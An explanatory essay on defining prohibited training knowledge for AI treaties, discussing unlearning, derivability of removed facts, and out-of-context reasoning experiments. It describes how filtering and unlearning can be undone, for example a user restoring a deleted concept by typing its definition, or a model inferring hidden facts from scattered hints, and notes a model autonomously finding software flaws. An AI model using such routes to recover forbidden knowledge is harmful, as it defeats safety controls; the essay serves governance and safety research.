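# Defining prohibited knowledge for AI models when it can be derived from permitted knowledge

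## What a clause on AI training content would have to do

Developers train general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, on broad data, and people can use them for many tasks. These models learn chemistry, biology and programming from the same text they learn grammar from, and one worry is that they could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build. States might respond with an international agreement that forbids developers to train models on the dangerous part of that knowledge. Its drafters would then have to define that part, which is difficult because some dangerous knowledge is derivable, meaning that someone can reach it by reasoning from harmless material without using a dangerous source.

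*Prohibited knowledge* is whatever the states want models not to have, however their clause describes it. *Permitted material* is everything the clause lets developers train on.

### How a model comes by its knowledge

A model learns from a training corpus of text, code and other data. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for any input. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text from the corpus, and a program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts well. Predicting the end of a sentence about chemistry requires some knowledge of chemistry, so by then the weights hold a good deal of it. The developer then fine-tunes the model, running a similar procedure on smaller and more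 carefully chosen data so that the model follows instructions or does a particular job. Fine-tuning is one kind of post-training.

An inspector who examined a finished model's weights would find billions of numbers and no record of which documents had shaped them. The model may also have learned the same fact from both a textbook and a thousand forum posts, in which case removing the textbook from the training data would change very little.

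A model can also use material that never went through training. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) counts as a model's knowledge the information in its weights, the text a user supplies while the model is running, and any documents it can retrieve. A clause on training content reaches only the first of these. If a user pastes in the manual of an unreleased camera, a chatbot will answer questions about the camera with no change to its weights. Models can also pick up a new task from a description in the input, an ability called *in-context learning* that the paper described as ubiquitous.

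### Four tests of a definition

A developer has to know what the clause forbids before a training run starts, because the only exact way to remove a document from a trained model is to train again without it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that large-scale development takes thousands of high-end chips running for several months. This requirement is the *notice* test. It is hard to meet here because an exact description of dangerous knowledge reveals some of that knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues point out the same problem in chatbots, where a refusal to give one particular recipe can show a malicious user which recipes are worth having. States could keep the description in a secret annex, but a university laboratory that has never seen the annex could then comply only by luck.

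*Coverage* is whether the wording catches what the states fear, which is someone making a weapon with a model's help. A clause on training has to use a proxy for that event, such as a file, a subject or a test score. Legal rules for new technologies often rely on proxies, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. A common failure of such rules is that the proxy is bad enough for a developer to obey every word and still produce the feared model.

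The wording must also meet the test of *restraint* by not restricting ordinary science. General-purpose models are useful because of their breadth, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and whether a given piece of data is harmful depends on its context. Filtering, or removing material before training, is expensive for a corpus this large. It is also error-prone and can leave the developer with a worse dataset. Programming is the clearest example of the conflict between usefulness and safety. Strong coding ability is highly valuable to legitimate users but could also help someone attack computer systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

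Finally, a clause needs *checkability*, which means that an inspector has something to examine. Baker and colleagues, who surveyed ways to verify agreements on AI, start from the condition that a rule concerns measurable properties of models, data or code. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue for constraints on AI development that outsiders can verify and audit. A ban on content is still hard to check. Baker and colleagues note that their methods cover a rule about 90 percent of a frontier model's training data but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the second rule with a small amount of computing.

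A ban on content applies to every document in the training corpus. Suppose, in round numbers, that a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains one forbidden manual of 200 pages, or about 100,000 tokens. The manual makes up one hundred-millionth of the corpus. If an inspector drew a random 1 percent of the documents, about 100 billion tokens, the sample would have about a 1 percent chance of including the manual.

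### Three specimen clauses

These wordings are inventions for illustration and come from no treaty.

> *Document clause:* No Party shall train a general-purpose model on a text or dataset listed in Annex A, or on a copy of one, or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so.

> *Topic clause:* No Party shall train a general-purpose model, or let anyone in its jurisdiction train one, on material about the design or production of a weapon listed in Annex B.

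> *Capability clause:* No Party shall train, or let anyone in its jurisdiction train, a general-purpose model that can substantially help a person without specialist training produce a weapon named in Annex B.

The document clause gives the clearest notice and is the easiest to check, at least if Annex A is public, because the developer and the inspector can both compare files with a list. It covers only the documents on that list. The topic clause covers far more, including documents that nobody has written yet, but its scope depends almost entirely on how the word "about" is interpreted.

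The capability clause comes closest to covering what the states fear, but developers may not know before training a model whether it will violate the clause. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do. They limit computing power instead because, they write, nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it. The clause would also have to define "substantial help", a problem AI companies have already faced in setting danger thresholds for their own models.

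Drafters could also name kinds of data by what a model would learn from them (a data-type clause). Or they could regulate the training's purpose (a purpose clause) or the steps the developer carries out (a procedure clause), without describing the knowledge.

### The difficulty, with tigers

Shumailov and colleagues use animals to illustrate the problem. In their example, knowledge of tigers is prohibited, and the model has six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with an ear, an eye and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger. Anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

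If the developer deletes every mention of tigers from the corpus, the trained model will lack the word but still have "cat", "big" and "striped". A user can then restore what was deleted by typing "by tiger I mean a big striped cat". Deleting "striped" as well would prevent this, but it would also remove the concept of a zebra, which nobody wanted to forbid.

If the annexes listed tigers, each specimen clause would fail in a different way. A developer could comply fully with the document clause by removing every listed book on tigers, and still have a model that can discuss them. Under the topic clause, lawyers would argue over whether a chapter on striped coats is material about tigers. Keeping the chapter would leave knowledge of tigers derivable, while removing it would also remove knowledge of zebras. The capability clause would cover the model, but the developer could not fix the violation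 by deleting texts about tigers, because those would already have been removed.

This is a toy example, and Shumailov and colleagues offer it as an argument without an experiment. Getting from cat to tiger takes one short definition, while making a weapon takes many steps, some of them hard to put in writing. Some early evidence suggests that this difference matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, removing harmful material from pre-training data may work better against complex behaviours, such as assisting in weapon development, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. How much of the removed knowledge a model can still derive is therefore an empirical question, and the answer probably differs by subject.

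### How close existing texts come

Some developers already filter training data voluntarily. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes "considerable safety filtering" of pre-training data. Proposals for agreements between states mostly regulate things other than training content.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is one of the most detailed proposals. Its drafters say they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. The draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, mainly by limiting the amount of training. Article IV sets the limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training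 runs above 10²³, and requires advance reporting of any run between 10²² and 10²⁴.

For a reported run, the treaty's agency gets supervised access to all the training data and may refuse the run if that access is inadequate. However, the draft does not list any forbidden content for inspectors to look for. Inspectors may also pause a run if they find "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This is the closest the draft comes to a capability clause, but it does not define the phrase.

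Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. That exemption may be sensible for preventing superintelligence, but it would be useless against prohibited knowledge. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. Ten passes of fine-tuning an existing 70-billion-weight model on the 200-page manual would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly one 24,000th of the reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. In theory, the same chips could finish the fine-tuning in under half a minute.

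The definitions in Article II are more useful for drafting a content clause. They define a "training run" as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning as well as pre-training, so a content clause built on this definition would still cover the manual if it were introduced during fine-tuning. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes "data curation" but excludes methods such as prompting that do not change the parameters, so it does not cover material that a user supplies to a running model.

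Article VIII looks most like a topic clause. It restricts research by subject, such as the design of more efficient AI chips, and by effect, such as any improvement in training methods that would raise a model's capabilities. States may not assist banned research, even by teaching or publishing it, and a standing division interprets the categories and can change them. But the article concerns what researchers know and publish about how to build AI, so a developer could comply with it fully and still train a small model on weapons manuals.

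Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a revised version in November 2025 that comes slightly closer to regulating training content. The advance report must now include all the training data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. They check the code against a whitelist of techniques, but there is no equivalent list for subject matter. The revision also narrows Article VIII to research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and expressly permits work on applications such as drug discovery. The earlier wording covered any improvement in the "efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", which is a good example of a definition that lacks restraint. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through all fifteen articles of the revised draft and mentions no forbidden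 training content.

Other proposals use different criteria. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and a colleague, centres on a limit on computing power. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, could include a protocol that sorts AI into tiers by risk. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers agree on common benchmarks. These would use perplexity, among other evaluations. Perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, but it does not show which subjects the model has learned.

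Baker and colleagues come closer with a table of hypothetical rules that includes a limit on frontier models specialising in military work. They suggest that states might specify this limit by restricting data, such as the use of weapons data. They add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications, so those uses would fall below the scale they set out to monitor.

A short entry in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes closest. Countries would agree on particularly dangerous knowledge that they do not want models to have, and developers would filter information about those topics out of the training data. Scher and Thiergart rate this as moderately easy to do but harder to verify, and suggest re-running part of the chips' work as one possible check. However, the agreement would cover knowledge, while the filter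 would remove only "information about these topics". In the tiger example, the developer had filtered out all the information about the topic, but someone could still get the knowledge from the model by typing one sentence.

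## When forbidden conclusions follow from permitted facts

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed from reading alone that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, some medical articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less prone to clump, while others reported that Raynaud's patients tend to have viscous blood and clumping platelets. The two groups of articles did not cite each other, and apparently nobody had put them together. Swanson called such unnoticed connections *undiscovered public knowledge*. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) says that two years after he published the idea, medical researchers reported the first clinical trial in which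 fish oil helped Raynaud's patients. His later subjects included migraine and, as *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes, viruses as weapons.

Suppose an agreement had forbidden developers to train models on the idea that fish oil helps with Raynaud's disease. A developer who searched the medical literature of 1985 would have found nothing to remove, because nobody had written about the idea yet. It could still have been derived from four ordinary findings.

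### A test for the drafter

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines this problem precisely. The paper is about *unlearning*, which means altering a trained model so that it loses some piece of knowledge, but the definitions work just as well for a corpus before training.

A *fact* links two things by a relation, as in "Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross". A *rule* produces new facts from old ones. One such rule is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. Given that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, the rule yields "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The *deductive closure* of a set of facts is the smallest set that contains them and to which the rules can add nothing new. To compute it, one applies every rule wherever it fits, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears.

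Write S for the facts in the corpus, R for the rules and Ω(S, R) for the closure. If a developer removes a set of facts U, what remains is S∖U. A forbidden fact f is then gone only if

f ∉ Ω(S∖U, R),

or in words, only if nobody can get f back by applying the rules to what is left. Deleting f and leaving its premises in place is what Wu and colleagues call *superficial* unlearning. A prohibition can hold only if the drafters can find a set U that passes this test and that they can afford to lose.

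### Counting what has to go

Swanson's four findings make a convenient example:

- a: fish oil lowers the viscosity of blood
- b: Raynaud's patients have viscous blood
- c: fish oil reduces the clumping of platelets
- d: Raynaud's patients have clumping platelets

The conclusion follows from a and b, or from c and d. Deleting a breaks the argument about viscosity but leaves the argument about platelets intact, so the developer has to delete one finding from each pair. That gives four choices: a and c, a and d, b and c, or b and d. Each is *minimal*, meaning that if the developer put either finding back, the conclusion would be derivable again. (Any document that states the conclusion outright has to go as well.)

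If a forbidden conclusion f has k separate derivations of m facts each, and no fact appears in two of them, a developer must delete k facts and can choose them in mᵏ ways. Swanson found eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. If each of those took two facts, a developer would have to delete eleven facts and could choose them in 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways. With 20 derivations of three facts each, there would be about 3.5 billion ways. The count of k facts also assumes that none of the facts can itself be derived. If one of them followed from two other facts, deleting it would achieve nothing until the developer also deleted one of those two.

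Some choices of which facts to delete remove more permitted conclusions than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supports 40 permitted conclusions about other diseases, b supports 5, c supports 30 and d supports 10, with no overlap. Deleting a and c removes 70 permitted conclusions, while deleting b and d removes only 15. But deleting b and d puts the whole loss on people who care about Raynaud's disease, because their model no longer knows two basic findings about it.

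Developers would also have to delete the same findings. Suppose one company deletes the findings about fish oil and another deletes the findings about Raynaud's disease. Both models pass the test, but a user who questions both can still collect all four findings and repeat Swanson's inference. An agreement would therefore have to specify which findings everyone must delete, and publishing that requirement would show readers where to look. For example, a ban on training models on the blood viscosity of Raynaud's patients would be a fairly strong hint about the forbidden conclusion.

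Real derivations share facts, which makes the best set of facts to delete hard to compute. If the conclusion followed from a and b, from a and c, or from a and d, a developer could block it by deleting only a, or could keep a and delete b, c and d. Finding the smallest set that contains at least one fact from every derivation is known in computer science as the *hitting set* problem. It is NP-hard, which in practice means that every known method can take impractically long on some large cases.

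Wu and colleagues had a similar problem finding the minimal set closest to what an unlearning method had removed. They settled for a program that works backwards from the forbidden fact, removes one random premise from each derivation, and then restores every fact it did not need to remove. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, repeated runs found 6 to 17 different minimal sets.

A drafter could probably accept an approximation too, since a poor choice only removes more than necessary. Starting with an incomplete list of derivations is much worse, because one missing derivation is enough to leave the forbidden fact derivable.

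### Removal from actual models

Wu and colleagues used invented families in their experiment because they found that real databases of facts were incomplete. For example, some entries recorded that country A bordered country B but not that B bordered A. Their dataset has 100 fictitious people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules about families. They trained four small language models on these facts, the largest with 8 billion weights. They then tried to remove 55 family relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, reverses training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted fact.

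They scored each attempt on *recall*, the share of a minimal set that the method removed, and on *accuracy*, the share of all other facts that the model still knew. No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which kept an average of 77 percent of the other facts once recall had reached 0.8. Even a recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard, because the forbidden fact remains derivable unless the method removes every member of some minimal set. Superficial unlearning, which deletes only the target fact, was much easier, and gradient ascent could do it with little damage.

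For a clause on training content, though, these results are less discouraging than they look. The accuracy score excludes the minimal set, so a perfect tool would have scored 100 percent by keeping all the other facts. The losses come from imprecise tools, which a developer who filters the corpus before training does not use. Filtering must still remove the minimal set, which has more than ten members for some facts in this dataset. Losing ten facts out of 700, or 1.4 percent, is tolerable for one forbidden fact but might not be for a long list of them.

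In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues tried to choose more carefully what to remove, and they used larger models. They worked with facts about Harry Potter characters that Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B had already learned. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same father.

For each target fact, the program questions the model about the first character, then about the names in its answers, looking for chains of facts that lead to the second character. It also searches the model's internal activations for names missing from the answers. Another language model then removes chains that do not support the target. Finally, the program computes a *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every remaining chain. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident about it. Computers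 can find minimum cuts quickly, which makes the hitting set problem manageable here, but the program has to treat every derivation as a path through a network from one character to another, and not all reasoning has that form.

The table gives results for 100 target facts with gradient ascent. A forgetting score of 1 means every tested chain is broken. The other columns give the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer did not change.

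| Facts removed | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby facts | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.799 | 0.885 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 0.707 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.926 | 0.745 |

Removing all the supporting facts severely damaged Gemma, which scored zero on a reasoning test afterwards. The minimum cut avoided this damage but left a good deal of the knowledge recoverable. On Qwen, the minimum cut came close to full removal but noticeably reduced the model's knowledge of nearby facts.

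Part of the trouble is that the search misses chains. On Gemma, it found 1,376 valid chains, compared with 2,794 in a reference network built from the books, and it found none for 7 of the 100 targets. Unlearning also worked less well as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to missed chains. People drafting an agreement would probably have a longer list, and they would not have a set of novels that contains all the relevant facts.

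Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, report that standard evaluations often overstate how well unlearning has worked because they ignore related facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark covering six unlearning algorithms and three models, found that removed facts leak out through alternative lines of reasoning.

### What the user brings

People who protect classified databases have worked on this difficulty since the 1980s. They call it the *inference problem*, in which a user allowed to see only low-level data deduces something secret from it. *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, a report by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, points out that this can happen without anyone breaking a security mechanism, because the leak comes from what the data mean.

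Inference is treated together with *aggregation*, where a collection needs more protection than any item in it. An employee's name and a salary figure may each be unclassified, but the link between them is sensitive. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in the US National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, applies the same reasoning to people who go under cover. It is not enough for an agency to check whether each fact in a cover story is secret, because an opponent can combine the facts.

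Database researchers responded with what amounts to a closure test on every answer. *Security checking in relational database management systems augmented with inference engines* describes a system that works out what a user could infer by combining an answer with the information already available at that user's level. The system releases the answer only if the user has clearance for everything that could be inferred. But as Ashby and colleagues explain, many researchers made a *closed-world assumption*, which requires the secret conclusion and the premises used to infer it to be in the database, whereas real adversaries also have specialist knowledge and common sense.

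The test f ∉ Ω(S∖U, R) rests on the same assumption, since it counts only facts in the corpus. Shumailov and colleagues show why that is too narrow for AI models. They divide knowledge into *axioms*, the smallest units, and *theorems*, which build on them. In the tiger example, "striped" is an axiom and "tiger" is a theorem, which a user could restore by typing a definition. This *ununlearning*, as they call it, works even against *exact* unlearning, where the altered model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the deleted data. No removal method can do better, so the argument also applies to filtering.

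The drafter's test therefore needs another term. If E stands for everything a user can supply, including definitions, the condition becomes

f ∉ Ω((S∖U) ∪ E, R).

This is a much harder test to pass. In 1985, all four of Swanson's findings were in medical libraries. If a developer deleted the finding about viscous blood in Raynaud's patients, a user could still look it up and paste it into the prompt. Under a strict reading of the condition, removing published facts from a corpus never makes a conclusion underivable.

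That conclusion is too strong, because the user has to know what to supply. Someone who types "by tiger I mean a big striped cat" already knows what a tiger is, but someone who has never heard of a link between Raynaud's disease and blood viscosity doesn't know there is anything to look up. Removal can still slow that person down, which may be worthwhile even if the test fails. Shumailov and colleagues also concede that models cannot perfectly solve some tasks from a description alone. They recommend that developers also screen users' queries and models' answers, though they expect this screening to have limits, partly because the same query can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

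### How far science resembles a rule book

All of this assumes a fixed list of rules, and even a list for families is hard to get right. As printed, one rule in Wu and colleagues' dataset is that if C is A's child and B's wife, then B is A's child. This wrongly classifies every son-in-law as a son. The rule about Camila Flores fails for stepchildren. Scientific rules have far more exceptions, and scientists keep adding new rules.

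Swanson's inference was not a strict deduction. Fish oil lowers blood viscosity and Raynaud's patients have viscous blood, but fish oil might still not help them, because the viscosity might be harmless or the effect too small to matter. Swanson and Smalheiser say that the method is meant to point out links that may be worth investigating, not to prove them. The database literature also allows for inferences weaker than deduction. Ashby and colleagues list *deductive* channels, where a formal proof leads from open data to the secret; *abductive* channels, where the proof needs extra assumptions; and *probabilistic* channels, where the probability of a forbidden inference exceeds an acceptable limit.

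A drafter would have to decide which of these count. If R contains only strict rules, the fish oil idea was not derivable in 1985 and the test would have missed it. Adding the rule "A affects B and B affects C, so A may affect C" would put thousands of speculative links in the closure. A developer who tried to keep out every link that looked dangerous would have to remove most of biology from the permitted facts.

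The closure also ignores the work that derivations take. It treats a conclusion twenty steps away the same as a conclusion one step away. If each step had a 90 percent chance of being right and nobody checked along the way, a twenty-step argument would be right about 12 percent of the time, and checking usually requires an experiment.

Finding the right premises takes work too. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* revisited Swanson's cases and ranked everything indirectly linked to each disease by the number of shared intermediate terms. Magnesium came 166th for migraine and fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's disease. A researcher who started from the top and spent one working day on each candidate would have reached fish oil after about four years. A good hunch would shorten the search, and a model that reads quickly might too, but experiments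 are needed to show how often models make such derivations unaided. Swanson and Smalheiser, who had built software to help with the search, still thought that recognising a meaningful link took a high level of subject expertise.

Reading is sometimes not enough to reach a conclusion. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, observes that inferences often need information that nobody has yet, which researchers then have to gather by experiment or survey. Swanson could infer from reading that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, but researchers had to give patients fish oil to find out how many it would help.

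A result like this cannot be derived from the permitted material, so k is zero in the test and a developer needs to delete only the result itself. A prohibition on training with such results is therefore much more likely to work, provided that users cannot look the results up. It works until somebody repeats the measurement and publishes it, or until a better theory lets people calculate the answer.

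## How much AI models work out that they were not taught

The deductive closure of a corpus contains everything that could be deduced from it with unlimited time and no mistakes. A real model derives only some of this, and how much depends on when it reasons. It can combine facts during training, so that the conclusion is in its weights before anyone asks. It can also combine them after a question arrives by writing out intermediate steps, a method called *chain of thought*. Or a user can put the missing information in the prompt, as with the definition of a tiger, and the model only has to apply it.

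*Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) similarly distinguishes open-book questions, where a model has documents to consult, from closed-book questions, where it has only what it absorbed in training. The distinction matters to drafters because a clause on training content does not cover material pasted into the prompt. If a model writes out its reasoning steps, the developer can at least monitor and block that text. Inference during training produces no such text, and it could put a forbidden conclusion into the model's weights even if the developer had filtered the corpus faithfully.

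### Inference during training

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI models work out facts they were not taught. The concern was that a developer might delete every statement of a hazardous fact from the training data but leave hints scattered through other documents. The test used the identity of a city as a harmless substitute for the hazardous fact.

The researchers picked Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a code name such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about how far, and in which direction, a coded city lay from a known one. They did this ten times, with different code names and wordings, using 25,225 examples for each model, or 5,045 per coded city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded one, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer. No example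 included a coded city's real name, so a filter for the sentence "City 50337 is Paris" would not have removed any of them.

When the models were asked afterwards what City 50337 was, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, they named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. They could also use the answer. When asked to pick a common food of that city from a list whose other entries came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right food a probability of 57 percent.

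The other four tasks have the same structure. The results in the table are for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What each training example showed | What the model had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction from a coded city to a known one | Which city it was | Right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a biased coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but its probabilities showed whether its coin had a bias of 0.7 or 0.8 in 22 of 24 models |
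| Functions | An input and output of an unnamed formula | The formula | Most simple formulas right, more complex ones often wrong |
| Mixture of functions | Three input-output pairs from one of two formulas | Which two formulas | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of some hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | Each hidden digit | 80% probability on the right digit |

The coin task shows that a model can combine many pieces of weak evidence. A single flip is little evidence of a coin's bias, and distinguishing a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips.

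The researchers tested whether the models had only memorised the examples and worked out the answer when questioned. They put up to 200 relevant examples into the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning it. It essentially failed at the locations, coins and parity tasks, so the fine-tuned models had probably made the inference during training. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them (the researchers left out functions because of the cost). They suggest that the ability may grow with scale, but caution that the two models may differ in other ways.

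Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, and thought models of the time unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. They made that judgement in 2024, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones it concerns. But the experiment also made the task easier than it would be with a filtered corpus. All the fine-tuning data was about the hidden cities, while real hints would be scattered among trillions of irrelevant tokens. The models had also learned about Paris in pre-training, so they only had to connect a new label to that information. A model trained without any text about Paris would be a closer match to filtering. It might still work out where City 50337 lies, but it would have no information about cafés or museums to connect with the location.

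However, the task is very easy for a reasoner who can calculate, since three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on a globe. The models had thousands of slightly noisy examples and still often got the answer wrong, although the researchers did not test how few they needed.

### From descriptions to examples, and back

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) examines a different inference, *abduction*, which is reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation. In this case, a model reads general descriptions during training and later has to recognise an instance. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained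 no sample replies. The researchers then showed the model some replies, as if it had written them itself, and asked the model its name.

After at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time. It had already done so 49 percent of the time with no replies to go on, which makes the result less impressive. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give the right name. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability.

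Their second experiment bears more directly on an agreement. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. After four rounds, a copy previously trained on Axolotl's description used the same share of such words as a copy without that training did after seven. If this holds more widely, removing descriptions of a dangerous skill from a training corpus could make the skill harder to add later by fine-tuning, even if the skill could still be derived. However, this is one result for one odd habit, and the effect did not appear in GPT-4o mini.

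Models can also infer a description from examples. According to the literature review in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure. In another of their experiments, training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it act as though it were from the 19th century in general. A reviewer checking the bird names for dangerous content would probably not have predicted this change in behavior.

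### Two facts from separate documents

Swanson's discovery combined findings from articles that did not cite each other. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested the simplest version of this on four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned the models on documents about invented couples. For example, one document stated that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 other couples, the training data also stated where one person's spouse was born, so that the models could learn how such questions work. The researchers then asked the models questions such as where Russ's spouse was born, for 243 couples whose answers the models had never seen stated directly.

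The models had learned both facts, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They mostly answered correctly when they could write out the steps ("the person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing").

Llama 3 8B did sometimes answer immediately and correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It also had some success when only one fact was invented. For example, the researchers taught it a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked who had created that language, a real fact from its pre-training. It got about 20 percent of such questions right. That is about a third of the roughly 64 percent it would have scored if it had always combined the facts it recalled, since it recalled the invented facts over 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent of the time.

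Tests on real facts can overstate how well models combine facts, because a model may have a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" can answer without knowing her birth year or which country hosted the Games that year. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

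A language model passes its input through a series of layers. To combine two facts, it must retrieve the first in one layer early enough for a later layer to look up the second, so a model that has learned both facts can still fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts, giving it every individual fact and some of the combinations. It learned to answer new combinations if it had already seen the second fact used as the second step in another combination, but it consistently failed if it had seen that fact only on its own. In the example of Russ, the lower layers would correctly identify Hay, but the upper layers could not use Hay to look up a birthplace, because training on individual facts had taught them only to turn a finished answer into output.

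Zhang and colleagues then made the model run its intermediate result through the same layers a second time, which greatly improved its performance on the combinations it had failed. Drafters should therefore not count on this weakness, because it comes from how developers currently build models, and an agreement meant to last for decades would have to keep working as designs change.

### Written steps and the search for a premise

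Most users have no reason to stop a model from writing out its reasoning, so the failures above matter mainly for what a model picks up in training without writing out steps. But even when models succeed with written steps, the experiments with invented couples do not test whether they can find a connection that the question leaves out. The question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" names both things the model has to find, a spouse and then a birthplace. Swanson's connecting idea, blood viscosity, does not appear in the question "What might help people with Raynaud's disease?", so a model would have to find it among thousands of possible ones to answer as he did.

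They also do not test *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Balesni and colleagues mention that OpenAI used reinforcement learning, here rewarding a model for correct final answers, to get more out of written steps. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B are older and simpler in this respect. Similar controlled experiments on the reasoning models of 2026 would be very useful to a drafter. There is already striking evidence from software that a recent model can search for and find unknown conclusions.

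### Code

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

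These flaws are derivable in much the same sense as Swanson's idea, since the software's developers had missed them even though each followed from code that anyone could read. Mythos Preview presumably read the code while it worked, so it was applying written reasoning to supplied material, and a clause on training content would not have covered that material.

A clause might still have applied to the skill if the skill came from training on dedicated security material. Anthropic describes it as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means that the model carries out long tasks on its own. Anthropic does not say in the announcement whether it also trained the model specifically for security work. But *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and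 that the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This fits the general advance described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks.

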